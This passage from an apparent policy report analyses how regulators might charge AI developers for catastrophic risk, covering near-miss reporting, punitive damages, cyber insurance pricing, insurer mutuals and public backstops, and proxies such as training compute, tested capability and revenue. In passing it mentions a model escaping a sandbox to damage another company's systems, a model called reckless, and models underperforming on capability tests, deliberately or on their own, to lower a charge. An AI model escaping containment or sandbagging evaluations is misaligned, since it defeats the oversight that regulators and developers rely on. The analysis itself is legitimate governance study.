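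Finally, some catastrophes might have no visible precursors. A terrorist group that uses a model to design a pathogen and then fails in the laboratory has no reason to tell anyone. For biological weapons, a regulator should therefore treat a lack of known near misses as only weak evidence of safety.

### Protected reports and punitive damages

In the invented case, the most serious precursor accounts for most of the charge. If the developer keeps it secret, the total falls to 0.002 and the charge falls from $24 million to $4 million per model. With ten models in use, the developer saves $200 million a year. It could save the same amount, without having to lie, by not looking for the precursor in the first place. Anthropic discovered its fourth incident while collecting records for METR to review and then chose to widen its search, which a company that expected to pay for whatever it found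 might not have done.

American aviation protects people who report their own mistakes. Since 1976 pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can fine pilots or suspend their licences, normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot filed a report within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

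If AI developers could also report anonymously, regulators would probably learn about more near misses. Regulators couldn't use these reports to charge a careless developer more than a careful one, but they could use them to revise the estimate for the whole industry, which was also the original purpose of the NRC's program. If five developers of equal size split the charge for the most serious precursor, the one that reported it would pay an extra $40 million a year instead of $200 million. It would still have some reason not to report, and its four rivals would pay for an incident they didn't cause.

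Weil takes nearly the opposite approach with his punitive damages for near misses. In the AXRP interview, he says the damages should depend on how much risk the developer created of harm too large to insure or compensate, and on how much preventing the actual accident would also have reduced that risk. A model that escapes from a sandbox and damages another company's systems would bring a large award, because better containment would also make a worse escape less likely. An accident with little connection to any catastrophe would bring a small award.

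Punitive damages awards could be very large. In Weil's example, the two risks amount to 8,100 expected deaths, or $81 billion at $10 million a life. If only one in ten developers that took such a risk ended up in court, the award would have to be $810 billion for developers to expect to pay the full cost. Many developers would be unable to pay such an award, just as they would be unable to pay for the catastrophe itself.

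Courts also can't act until someone has suffered harm and sues. The maintainer who refused Mythos 5's code lost little but time. Hugging Face suffered a breach, but its chief executive praised OpenAI's cooperation. Current American law generally allows punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits their size relative to the victim's compensation. Anthropic calls Mythos 5's behaviour reckless, but a court would consider whether the company itself acted recklessly.

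Precursor analysis suits near misses that harm nobody, because analysts can score an event without waiting for a lawsuit. It works best if reporting is compulsory, as it is for reactor operators, and if hiding a near miss costs much more than reporting it. Courts could then reserve punitive damages for developers that caused harm after ignoring earlier warnings.

### Refunds and surcharges

A regulator shouldn't replace the developer's estimate completely with the rate from near misses, since both are uncertain. Insurers often face the same choice between a customer's own claims record and the rate for similar customers, and they use a weighted average. For AI, it would be

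new estimate = (w × r + S) / (w + n),

where r is the original estimate, S is the sum of the precursors' probabilities, n is the number of model-years observed, and w is the number of model-years of experience that the original estimate is worth. If the regulator sets w at 50 in the invented case, the new estimate is 1.25 in 10,000, and the charge per model rises from $1 million to $12.5 million.

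The regulator can apply the new estimate to future bills only, or to past ones as well. The developer has paid $50 million for its 50 model-years and would have paid $625 million under the new estimate, so a full surcharge would be $575 million. A sensible rule would waive the surcharge for a developer that reported its near misses promptly and impose it on one that left others to find them. A developer that reports would still face higher future bills, but it could reduce them by fixing what went wrong.

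The same formula can produce a refund. Suppose another developer declared a risk of 1 in 10,000 and paid $500 million for 50 model-years, during which its precursors added up to 0.001. The new estimate is 6 in 100,000. The developer would have owed $300 million at that level of risk, so the regulator would return $200 million.

A developer with poor monitoring would also record few precursors and get a refund. To prevent this, the regulator could have outside testers stage harmless near misses and see how many the developer notices. If it notices half, the regulator should double the recorded total before using the formula, and a developer that notices very few should get no refund. Even a developer that searches for precursors may overlook some, as Anthropic did in its first search.

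Paying a refund is easier than collecting a surcharge later, because by then the developer may have spent the money or closed. A regulator that is unsure of an estimate therefore has a reason to set the first charge fairly high and refund part of it later.

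## What cyber insurance shows about pricing rare, correlated losses

Insurers also charge more when they are unsure of a risk. They have sold cover against cyberattacks for more than two decades. Cyber losses resemble AI losses because attackers keep changing their methods and one failure can hit thousands of companies at once. The record of cyber insurance is therefore probably the best guide to how well a market could price AI risk.

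### What goes into a premium

A premium covers the insurer's expected loss, its running costs, and a return for the investors whose capital pays the claims in bad years. How much capital the insurer needs depends heavily on whether losses are *correlated*, meaning that they strike many customers at once because they share a cause.

Suppose an insurer covers ten firms that each have a 1% chance a year of losing $1 billion. Its expected loss is

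10 × 1% × $1 billion = $100 million a year,

whether or not the losses are correlated. If they are independent, two or more firms will have a loss in the same year only about once in 234 years. If all ten depend on the same cloud provider and fail together, the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $10 billion.

Suppose the insurer wants to be able to pay every claim in at least 199 years out of 200. The table is based on assumed running costs of $30 million a year and investors who want a return five percentage points higher than their capital earns in safe investments.

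| | Capital needed | Yearly cost of capital | Premium per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent losses, known probability | $1 billion | $50 million | $18 million |
| Independent losses, uncertain probability | $2 billion | $100 million | $23 million |
| All ten firms fail together | $10 billion | $500 million | $63 million |

In the middle row, the insurer thinks each firm's true chance of a loss is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%. The average is still 1%, so the expected loss doesn't change. But whichever figure is right applies to all ten firms, which raises the overall chance of two or more losses in the same year to about 1 in 136. The insurer therefore needs a second billion dollars of capital, which adds $5 million to each premium.

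Some losses are too large for an insurer to spread across its customers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that when one loss could exceed everything else the insurer covers, each new customer can add more risk than its premium covers.

A government can't use a premium directly as an estimate of risk. Dividing the $63 million premium by the $1 billion of cover gives 6.3%, more than six times the true probability of 1%. The accident rates that researchers inferred from reactor premiums have the same weakness. To work out the true probability, the government would have to know the insurer's costs, its capital and the return its investors want.

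### How cyber insurers set prices

Cyber insurers usually start with a long questionnaire about the customer's security. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that these forms often miss important details, such as how a company has set up its encryption. A company might truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password, even though some administrators can log in without it. Because insurers can't measure security well, they base most premiums on the customer's revenue or industry.

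In 2019, Romanosky and colleagues studied policies that insurers had filed with American state regulators and found more variety. Some insurers charged a flat rate, others adjusted it for revenue and industry, and the more sophisticated ones also used applicants' answers about security.

Insurers can also refuse to cover companies that lack certain protections, and many now require firewalls, encryption and multi-factor authentication. But Schwarcz and Wolff say that insurers often lack good evidence about which protections work best. Even an insurer's own claims files may not show what protections a victim had, because the lawyers whom insurers supply to oversee investigations sometimes keep this out of the record in case somebody uses it in a lawsuit.

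To guard against correlated losses, insurers estimate how much they would owe if, say, a large cloud provider failed. Some write scenarios, and others calculate the loss they expect to exceed only once in 100 or 250 years. Trout collects several such estimates for the United States, including $23.8 billion in insured losses in selected scenarios, from 2019, and a 1-in-250-year loss of $30 billion, from 2023. No cyber event has yet cost insurers close to that much, so nobody can tell whether 250 years is the right interval.

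Insurers then limit what they could owe. They cap the payout on each policy, make customers pay the first part of any loss, exclude some kinds of disaster, and pass about half of their premiums to reinsurers, which insure insurers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that a company with cyber insurance recovers 28% of its losses from an average breach. Across the economy, insurance covers between 1% and 10% of cyber losses.

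### Loss ratios from NotPetya to CrowdStrike

The usual test of insurers' pricing is the *loss ratio*, the claims they pay as a share of the premiums they earn. According to Trout, insurers typically aim for 40% to 60%. A ratio above 90% suggests they charged too little or had unexpectedly high claims, and one below 40% suggests they charged too much.

| Event | Insured losses | Effect on cyber insurers |
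|---|---|---|
| WannaCry and NotPetya, two malicious programs that spread worldwide in 2017 | $60 million and $3 billion | Loss ratio of 32.4%, lower than in earlier years; stable premiums until 2019 |
| Surge in ransomware, 2020–21 | Many separate attacks | Steep rise in loss ratios; insurers doubled or tripled many premiums |
| Faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike, 2024 | $400 million to $1.5 billion | No large rise in premiums, according to early reports |

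Trout concludes that insurers have priced catastrophic cyber risk fairly well overall. Even the worst-hit insurers selling the largest and most complex policies rarely had loss ratios above about 130%, and they typically recovered within a year or two.

Cyber insurers did not pay for all the insured losses from NotPetya, so the 2017 figure is less impressive than it looks. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion, nearly half of the insured total, from its property insurers. Those insurers had probably charged little or nothing for cyberattack risk.

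Trout attributes the bad years of 2020 and 2021 to Covid-19, which sent employees home to work on poorly protected computers. In his view, the insurers' mistake was failing to foresee a pandemic, not mispricing cyberattacks, and loss ratios have since returned to their earlier level. But Schwarcz and Wolff date the surge in ransomware claims to 2019 and 2020, so it began before the pandemic. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose lead author is Trout, also partly blames insurers, who might have limited the surge by competing less for customers and requiring multi-factor authentication sooner.

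Loss ratios are also a poor guide to whether insurers have priced rare disasters correctly. The insurer of the ten firms that fail together would have a loss ratio of zero in 99 years out of 100 and nearly 1,600% in the other. If it charged half of what it should, its ratio would still be zero in almost every year, and it would have an 82% chance of going 20 years without a claim. The cyber figures are good evidence that insurers can price common losses, fair evidence that they can price events costing a few billion dollars, and almost no evidence that they can price events ten times as large.

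### Whether insurers can tell a careful company from a careless one

Schwarcz and Wolff believe cyber insurers never learned to set premiums according to each company's security. Insurers lacked data because companies hid most attacks, and past claims were a poor guide once attackers changed their methods. Closer inspections would have helped, but brokers and customers wanted a quick assessment, and insurers that insisted on a thorough one could lose business to rivals. A company that improved its security therefore often paid the same premium as before. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to do no better with most AI risks. They think insurers would not make AI much safer but would help developers limit their liability, for example by bringing in lawyers early to keep evidence out of court.

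Trout accepts that good loss ratios are weak evidence that each customer pays the right price. Suppose an insurer covers equal numbers of careful firms, with a 0.5% chance of a $1 billion loss, and careless ones, with a 1.5% chance. If it charges every firm the same premium, its total income can be exactly right. But a careless firm that spent $3 million a year to become careful would prevent $10 million of expected losses and still pay the same premium.

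Trout replies that crude prices are still useful. A premium that rises with the scale of a company's operations gives the company a reason to do less, and he thinks competition leads AI developers to release products too quickly and too widely. Insurers can also require safeguards that they can't price. He suggests requiring defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads.

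Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would gain from a larger market for AI insurance. He says in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) that he completed the research before joining and that the company did not fund it.

His point about crude prices seems right, but it only weakly supports using insurance to measure risk. A premium based on revenue works much like a tax on revenue, which a government could collect without an insurer. Schwarcz and Wolff's objection is more serious for a charge meant to reward safety, because that charge has to be lower for the safer of two companies of the same size.

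However, their evidence comes from a market with many thousands of customers, most of them too small to justify a close inspection. Only a few companies train the most capable AI models. An insurer with a billion dollars at stake on each could afford to send a team of specialists, much as nuclear insurers send engineers to rate each plant. It would also have fewer customers over which to spread its mistakes, so it would have another reason to inspect each one carefully. Cyber insurance is a better comparison for the thousands of businesses that use AI models than for the companies that develop them.

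### Insurers' retreat from AI

Most business insurance policies do not mention AI, so they cover AI losses without charging for them. American insurers treated terrorism the same way before September 2001, usually including it in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks that month cost them $32.5 billion. They then excluded terrorism or raised prices steeply, and the premium that Chicago's O'Hare airport paid per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold, according to Trout. The true risk of terrorism presumably changed far less. A government that relied on insurance prices to estimate the risk would have greatly underestimated it before the attacks and perhaps greatly overestimated it afterwards.

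Insurers are starting to exclude AI before a disaster happens. CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. A few specialist insurers explicitly cover AI, but they limit cover to $25–50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, which is 0.3% of a $100 billion catastrophe loss.

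They are cautious partly because AI losses could be highly correlated. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so a flaw in one model could lead to thousands of claims at once. CSIS says that no insurer has yet priced this risk credibly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers exclude losses caused by failures at model suppliers, at least for now, so that they can afford to cover other AI losses. If insurers follow this advice, more businesses will be able to buy cover, but there will be no market price for the losses that most resemble a catastrophe.

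Anthropic warned investors about the same gap in the prospectus it published in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the warning that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The prospectus also says the industry may lack the expertise, according to *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026). Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable danger in a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely, but it is better evidence about insurance, which Anthropic has tried to use. Its insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster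 could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

### Compulsory cover, mutuals and public backstops

Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance, with each policy lasting a year and covering the whole company. The insurer would look at the computing power used in training, test results, and how widely the company released its models. It would reassess the company after any large change, such as a new training run or a decision to let people download a model. It would charge more when the evidence was ambiguous, so a developer could lower its premium by making its models easier to evaluate.

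Trout thinks a broad requirement with low limits would do little good. He would make developers buy a large amount of cover for a short list of catastrophic risks, and would not let any developer buy it from an insurer it owns alone. He hopes that developers would then form a *mutual*, an insurer owned jointly by its customers. If they couldn't agree on one, ordinary insurers would share the risk through a joint association, probably at substantially higher premiums.

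A mutual could borrow engineers from its members, who know more about AI than any insurer does. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), Dattani, Trout and another colleague at their company add that a mutual could enforce standards, review members' accidents and pay for shared safety research. Anesthesiologists and their insurers did something similar when they pooled confidential records of malpractice claims to work out which practices were safest. Doctors who adopted those practices got discounts of 15% to 25%. Deaths under anesthesia fell from about one patient in 10,000 in the 1970s to about one in 100,000 by the 1990s, though other improvements in medicine probably helped.

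Members of a mutual would have good reason to notice if one of them was riskier than it admitted, because they would pay for its accidents. They would have less reason to correct an error that lowered everyone's premium. A mutual is therefore more likely to rank its members' risks correctly than to estimate the total risk correctly.

A mutual also can't pay out more than its members and reinsurers can supply. Five developers with $20 billion each could in theory cover a $100 billion loss, but a catastrophe caused by AI would probably wipe out much of the value of all five just as they had to pay. Shared liability, under which the other developers pay what the responsible one cannot, has the same weakness. Friedman would normally make the responsible company use up its own money first, so that it still has a strong reason to be careful. He suggests setting the others' shares with a formula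 based on factors such as computing power and revenue.

Several proposals therefore have the government back private insurers. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes compulsory insurance for developers, an industry pool for frequent smaller losses, and federal reinsurance for the largest ones. The American terrorism insurance programme already works roughly this way and caps total payouts at $100 billion a year. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that private insurers will offer some cover for AI catastrophes costing less than about $50 billion and almost none above that.

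A public backstop makes it more likely that victims receive compensation, but if developers get it for free, they have less reason to prevent the losses it covers. Trout notes that a well-priced backstop would work like a Pigouvian tax. To set that price, the government would need its own estimate of the probability of a catastrophe.

### Losses above the policy limit

A premium doesn't reflect losses above the policy limit, because the insurer never pays them. Suppose two developers each have a $10 billion policy and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster each year. One developer's disaster would cost $10 billion and the other's $10 trillion. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year for each, so it charges them the same premium, although the second developer's expected loss is a thousand times as large.

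Even below the limit, a premium mostly reflects smaller and more common accidents. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 100 chance of a $1 billion accident and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $100 billion catastrophe. On a $10 billion policy, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year for the accident and $1 million for the catastrophe. If the catastrophe becomes twice as likely, the insurer's expected payment rises by only 9%, from $11 million to $12 million, while the total expected loss rises by 50%, from $20 million to $30 million. A change in the insurer's costs or in the return its investors demand could easily hide the extra $1 million.

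Insurers often sell large policies in layers, each covering a different range of losses, and a government could use the prices of these layers to estimate the chance of even larger losses. If the prices implied a 1 in 100 chance of losses above $1 billion and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losses above $10 billion, the government might guess a 1 in 10,000 chance of losses above $100 billion. That guess is reasonable if the largest disasters are bigger versions of the smaller ones, as with failures of cloud services, but much less so for an engineered pandemic, which may have no smaller version that an insurer would pay for.

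Weil concedes that extreme risks are unlikely to affect premiums. He would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the risks that premiums leave out. He also argues that many precautions reduce both extreme losses and the losses that premiums reflect.

This argument is convincing for containment and security against theft, but it doesn't work for every safeguard. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of helping someone start a pandemic as costly as Covid-19, which did $16 trillion of damage to the United States. A biology filter that halved this chance would save the country an average of $800 million a year. It would save the insurer of a $10 billion policy only $500,000 a year, so the insurer would have no reason to offer a discount large enough to pay for a $5 million filter.

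A government could therefore leave losses up to the policy limit to insurers and charge developers only for the expected loss above it.

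## Charging on compute, capability or scale instead

To charge for losses above the policy limit, the government still needs an estimate of how likely they are. For some models, no estimate will be good enough to set the charge. The government can then charge for a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the probability, such as the amount of computation used to train the model.

### What a good proxy needs

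The American nuclear indemnity fee that Trout describes was a charge on a proxy, a plant's maximum power output. At, say, $30 per megawatt, a 3,000-megawatt plant would owe $90,000 a year. Its owner could have halved the fee by building a plant half the size. That incentive is reasonable, since a larger reactor holds more radioactive material. But once the plant was running, nothing the owner did would change the fee. Davis-Besse, for example, would have owed the same amount whether or not acid was eating through its reactor lid.

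A reactor's power is easy to measure, hard to fake, and somewhat related to the harm an accident would do. A good proxy must also fall when the firm acts more safely, but most proxies for AI risk don't.

| Proxy | Can the regulator measure it? | Can the developer fake it? | Does it track risk? | Does it fall when the developer acts more safely? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | With difficulty | Loosely | No |
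| Tested capability | Yes, for some abilities | Yes, by making the model do badly | Fairly well for misuse | Only if the developer removes a dangerous ability |
| Revenue | Yes | With difficulty | Weakly | No |
| Amount of use | Mostly | Sometimes | Better for accidents than for attacks | No |

A proxy that ignores safety can lose most of the benefit of a charge. Cicala, Hémous and Olsen (2023), in *Adverse Selection as a Policy Instrument*, compared two ways to tax methane leaks from oil and gas wells in Texas and New Mexico. They estimate that a tax on the wells' output, set at the average rate of leakage, would cut emissions by about 4%. A tax on the methane itself would cut them by 80%, because owners would fix leaks and the leakiest wells would produce less.

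### How much of the benefit a proxy captures

There is a simple way to grade a proxy, according to Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues (2020), in *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies*. An analyst fits a straight line that predicts each product's harm from the proxy, and the government charges the predicted amount. Under certain assumptions, the share of a perfect charge's benefit that this captures is R-squared, a standard measure of how well the line fits:

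R² = 1 − Σ(hᵢ − tᵢ)² / Σ(hᵢ − h̄)².

Here hᵢ is the harm from product i, tᵢ is the charge on it, and h̄ is the average harm. "Benefit" means the improvement over charging h̄ on every product, not over having no charge.

In this invented example, two models took 10^26 operations to train and two took three times as many.

| Model | Expected loss per year | Uniform charge | Charge based on compute |
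|---|---|---|---|
| Small, careful developer | $5 million | $20 million | $10 million |
| Small, careless developer | $15 million | $20 million | $10 million |
| Large, careful developer | $10 million | $20 million | $30 million |
| Large, careless developer | $50 million | $20 million | $30 million |

With amounts in millions of dollars, the squared errors add up to 1,250 for the uniform charge and 850 for the compute charge. R-squared is 1 − 850/1,250, or 32%, so the compute charge captures about a third of the possible improvement.

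Proxies used in practice vary widely in how well they work. American fuel-economy rules treat two cars with the same rating alike, even if one model typically lasts for many more miles. Jacobsen and colleagues found that the ratings explained only 29% of the variation in cars' lifetime carbon emissions. They also found that rules based on an older laboratory test of fuel economy still captured more than 95% of the possible benefit, despite the test's errors. Leaving out how long cars last therefore did much more damage than random errors in measuring their fuel economy. A charge on compute also leaves out something important, because it ignores everything a developer does to make its model safe.

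The result depends on assumptions that probably don't hold for AI. One is that the harm from each product stays the same whatever the charge. Suppose the careless developer of the large model could spend $5 million a year to become as careful as its rival, preventing $40 million of expected losses. A perfect charge would give it a reason to do so, unlike a compute charge. R-squared doesn't capture this difference, so 32% is too high.

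Another assumption is that errors in the charge are unrelated to which products are close substitutes. The two large models presumably compete for the same customers. The compute charge is $20 million too high for the careful developer and $20 million too low for the careless one, so some customers would switch to the more dangerous model.

Nobody knows how well compute predicts catastrophic harm from AI, as measured by R-squared, because no such catastrophe has happened. Analysts could use experts' risk estimates in place of data on harm, but those estimates differ by factors of a hundred or more. Many experts also judge a model's risk partly from its size, so a good fit between compute and their estimates might show only that they pay attention to compute.

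### Training compute

A regulator can count the operations in a training run in two ways. It can multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they reach, and the running time. If 10,000 chips can each do 10^15 operations a second and run at 40% of that speed for 90 days, they do about 3.1 × 10^25 operations. It can also use the rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10^25 operations.

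A developer that understated its compute would have to make both calculations agree. If it rents its chips, its figures would also have to match the cloud company's logs. According to Irwin and colleagues, these logs already show whether a customer is training a model or running one.

The model in this example would be above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations but below the 10^26 threshold in the laws of California, New York and Illinois. A charge could also be based on the number of operations, but that number becomes a worse guide to risk over time, for three reasons.

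First, better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a model. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, then after two years a developer can reproduce a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations using a ninth as many. The new model is as dangerous as the old one, but its developer owes 89% less and the model falls below the three states' threshold. Trout's proposed fee would correct for this with an efficiency factor, but developers keep their best algorithms secret and would gain if the agency set the factor too low.

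Developers can also lower a charge on compute through *distillation*, which means training a small model to imitate a large one's answers. If the large model took 10^27 operations to train and the small one took 10^25, the developer pays a hundredth as much for the small one, although the small model may keep much of the large one's ability. A regulator could add the large model's operations to the small one's total, but a company that trained on answers from a foreign rival's model may not know how many operations that model took.

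Finally, users can improve a model's results with more *computation at run time*, by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. A count of training computation does not include this.

It is hard to say how quickly all this makes a fixed threshold obsolete, but one indication is how soon models that anyone can download catch up with the best closed ones. In 2025 they were six to ten months behind on cyber tasks, and AISI has since found a smaller gap. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* puts the gap at four months, with much lower running costs. AISI cautions that downloadable models may not catch up as quickly with the larger advances closed models made in spring 2026.

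Compute has an advantage over the other proxies because the regulator can charge for it before training begins, when there is no model to test or sell.

### Tested capability

Testing what a model can do avoids these problems, because a capable model scores well however its developer trained it. AISI measures hacking ability with cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to break into. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended range. A later version completed it in six of ten attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten.

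AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI had expected the range to last "for a lot longer", a phrase quoted in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026).

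If a government charged in proportion to success on Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol would owe nothing and GPT-6 Astra the maximum. The two models differ less on other tests. The results below, except those for Zero Energy, come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Increase in a proportional charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy | 0% | 100% | From nothing to the maximum |
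| FrontierCyber, easy tasks | 14% | 63% | 4.5 times |
| FrontierCyber, medium tasks | 15% | 30% | 2 times |
| FrontierCyber, hard tasks | 17% | 39% | 2.3 times |
| FrontierCyber, elite tasks | 0% | 0% | No charge for either |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 2.2 times |

A single test is a poor basis for a charge. Zero Energy clearly distinguishes GPT-5.6 Sol from GPT-6 Astra but can't distinguish Astra from anything better. A regulator would need tests at many levels of difficulty and would have to keep adding harder ones.

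The same problem affects *capability tiers*, in which the charge jumps when a model passes a set test. If the annual charge rises from $10 million to $100 million when a model first solves a certain range, a developer would be willing to pay up to $90 million a year to have its model narrowly fail.

A developer charged on capability might be able to lower its charge without making its model weaker. No model solves Zero Energy 12 times by luck, so a high score is strong evidence of ability, but a low score may mean only that nobody tried hard. The developer could test the model with poor tools or too little time, or train it to fail at tasks that look like a test. The model might also underperform without anyone telling it to. Even when the testing is honest, failures leave a lot of doubt, since a model that failed 12 runs could still have a true success rate of up to 22%.

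Public testers can reduce the problem by using their own tools and giving the model plenty of time. They can also train a copy of the model on similar tasks, which often brings out a hidden ability, and compare test scores with customers' experience. If a model fails hacking tests but finds serious software flaws for paying customers, the regulator should be suspicious of the test scores.

A charge on capability is a charge on gross risk, meaning risk before safeguards, so it gives developers little reason to add safeguards. AISI ran the Zero Energy test with the models' cyber safeguards off and no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The charge falls if the developer removes the ability itself, for example by leaving dangerous biology research out of the training data. Hacking ability is harder to remove, because a model that can find flaws in order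 to fix them can usually also exploit them.

### Revenue and use

Tax authorities already audit revenue, and a charge on revenue rises with a developer's ability to pay. But revenue has little to do with the risk of a catastrophe. A company that gives its model away might owe nothing, even though anyone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards.

A charge on use would track risk more closely, at least for accidents. Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, set as a percentage of what customers pay for the tokens a model processes. The tax isn't meant to charge for risk, and some of its features would make little sense in a charge that was. For example, it exempts sales to businesses that use AI to provide other services, but an attacker can pose as one.

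Even without that exemption, the tax would barely affect an attacker. AISI puts the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy at $168, so a 10% tax would add about $17 to the cost of breaking into a well-defended network. The developer would pay the same tax on $168 of harmless use, such as translating novels.

A tax at the point of sale also misses models that nobody sells. Irwin and colleagues see a major gap in their scheme when companies run downloaded models on their own computers. A developer's internal use may be the larger gap for catastrophic risk. Anthropic would owe nothing for its unreleased Model 2, however much risk the model posed inside the company. A government could charge developers for all the computation they use to run their models, whether or not anyone pays for the results.

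Tokens are also hard to count. Different models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens, and many generate reasoning tokens that neither the customer nor an auditor sees. Irwin and colleagues suggest that when authorities can't verify a company's count, they should charge a standard rate based on average use for that type of model.

### Default values that developers can challenge

A government could build the whole charge around a default value like that standard rate. It would charge every developer a standard amount, based on compute or capability, unless the developer proved that its risk was lower. This would give developers a reason to act safely, which a charge based on compute or capability alone doesn't give them.

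Cicala and colleagues worked out what happens if the default also rises as safer firms leave it. In their model, the government knows total pollution but not how much each firm emits. Each firm can either pay for verification and be taxed on its own emissions, or pay a tax based on the average emissions of the unverified firms. The cleanest firms get verified first, which raises the average for the rest, so the next cleanest gain by getting verified too.

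Suppose five AI developers have expected losses of $2 million, $6 million, $12 million, $30 million and $50 million a year. The regulator knows only the total, $100 million, and each developer would have to spend $15 million a year to prove its risk.

| Round | Default charge | Developer that proves its risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 million | The one at $2 million |
| 2 | $24.5 million | The one at $6 million |
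| 3 | $30.7 million | The one at $12 million |
| 4 | $40 million | None |

Disclosure stops in the fourth round, because the developer at $30 million would have to spend $15 million on proof to save $10 million. That developer overpays by $10 million a year, and the most dangerous developer underpays by the same amount. If proof cost only $5 million, the developer at $30 million would also disclose, and the most dangerous one would owe its full $50 million.

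In the first round, the safest developer saves $18 million, and the other four together pay $18 million more. The $15 million spent on proof is a real cost to society, which gains only if the more accurate charges change what developers do. Cicala and colleagues find that the government should normally charge a fee for verification, because otherwise too many firms would pay for proof just to shift the tax onto others.

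The European Union's carbon border adjustment mechanism charges importers for the carbon dioxide released in making steel, cement and some other goods abroad, and it uses default values for those emissions. Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2025/2621* (2025) reproduces the regulation that explains how the EU sets them. For most goods, the default is the average for the country of origin plus a mark-up, because an individual factory may be dirtier than its country's average. Where the data are too poor, the default is the average of the ten exporting countries with the highest emissions for that product. For some steel imports, the Commission adopted the 90th percentile of the reported figures if that was higher than its original default, according to Eurometal's *Draft CBAM default values act clarifies revision logic*.

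The usual mark-up is 10% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 30% from 2028 (OPIS, *Provisional CBAM Calculation Values Pass Committee Vote*). If a country's steel averages 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne, the default rises from 2.2 in 2026 to 2.6 in 2028. An importer whose supplier emits 2.5 does better with the default in 2026 but with verified figures in 2028. If the supplier emits 3, the importer will always choose the default, and the mark-up only reduces its gain.

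The EU also requires manufacturers that claim not to know where a material came from to use the figure for the country with the highest emissions, so they gain nothing by hiding the origin. A regulator could apply a similar rule to AI companies that build on someone else's model. A company that won't say which model it started from would pay the default charge for the riskiest one available.

Besides the cost of proof, disclosure could stall because there may be too few verifiers, which is one reason the EU is phasing in its mark-up. Developers could also shop for the lowest estimate. Suppose a developer's true expected loss equals the $20 million default, and each verifier is equally likely to estimate $10 million, $20 million or $40 million. A developer that hires three verifiers and submits only the lowest estimate has a 70% chance of halving its charge. The regulator should therefore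 see every estimate and use the average.

Developers can also leave for countries without a charge. Cicala and colleagues studied Brazilian steel exports and found that the best-designed scheme would achieve nearly three-quarters of the benefit of a global carbon tax. But if every clean producer could opt in, the scheme would do slightly worse than an ordinary carbon tariff, because dirtier producers would expand to supply other countries. An AI developer could similarly sell its riskiest model elsewhere, and a catastrophe that began there could spread worldwide.

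The most serious obstacle is that the method requires the regulator to know the total risk. Scientists can estimate how much methane is above an oil field, but nobody can measure the total risk from AI. If the regulator in the example wrongly believed the total was $50 million, the default would start at $10 million. If proof cost $5 million, the two safest developers would come forward and the default would stop at $14 million. The developers at $30 million and $50 million would each pay $14 million, and nothing in the process would reveal that the regulator's total was too low.

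As with refunds for near misses, a regulator that is unsure of the total would do better to set a high default charge and lower it as developers submit evidence. A small company that can't afford to produce that evidence might then owe far more than its model's risk justifies, unless the government pays for the verifier.
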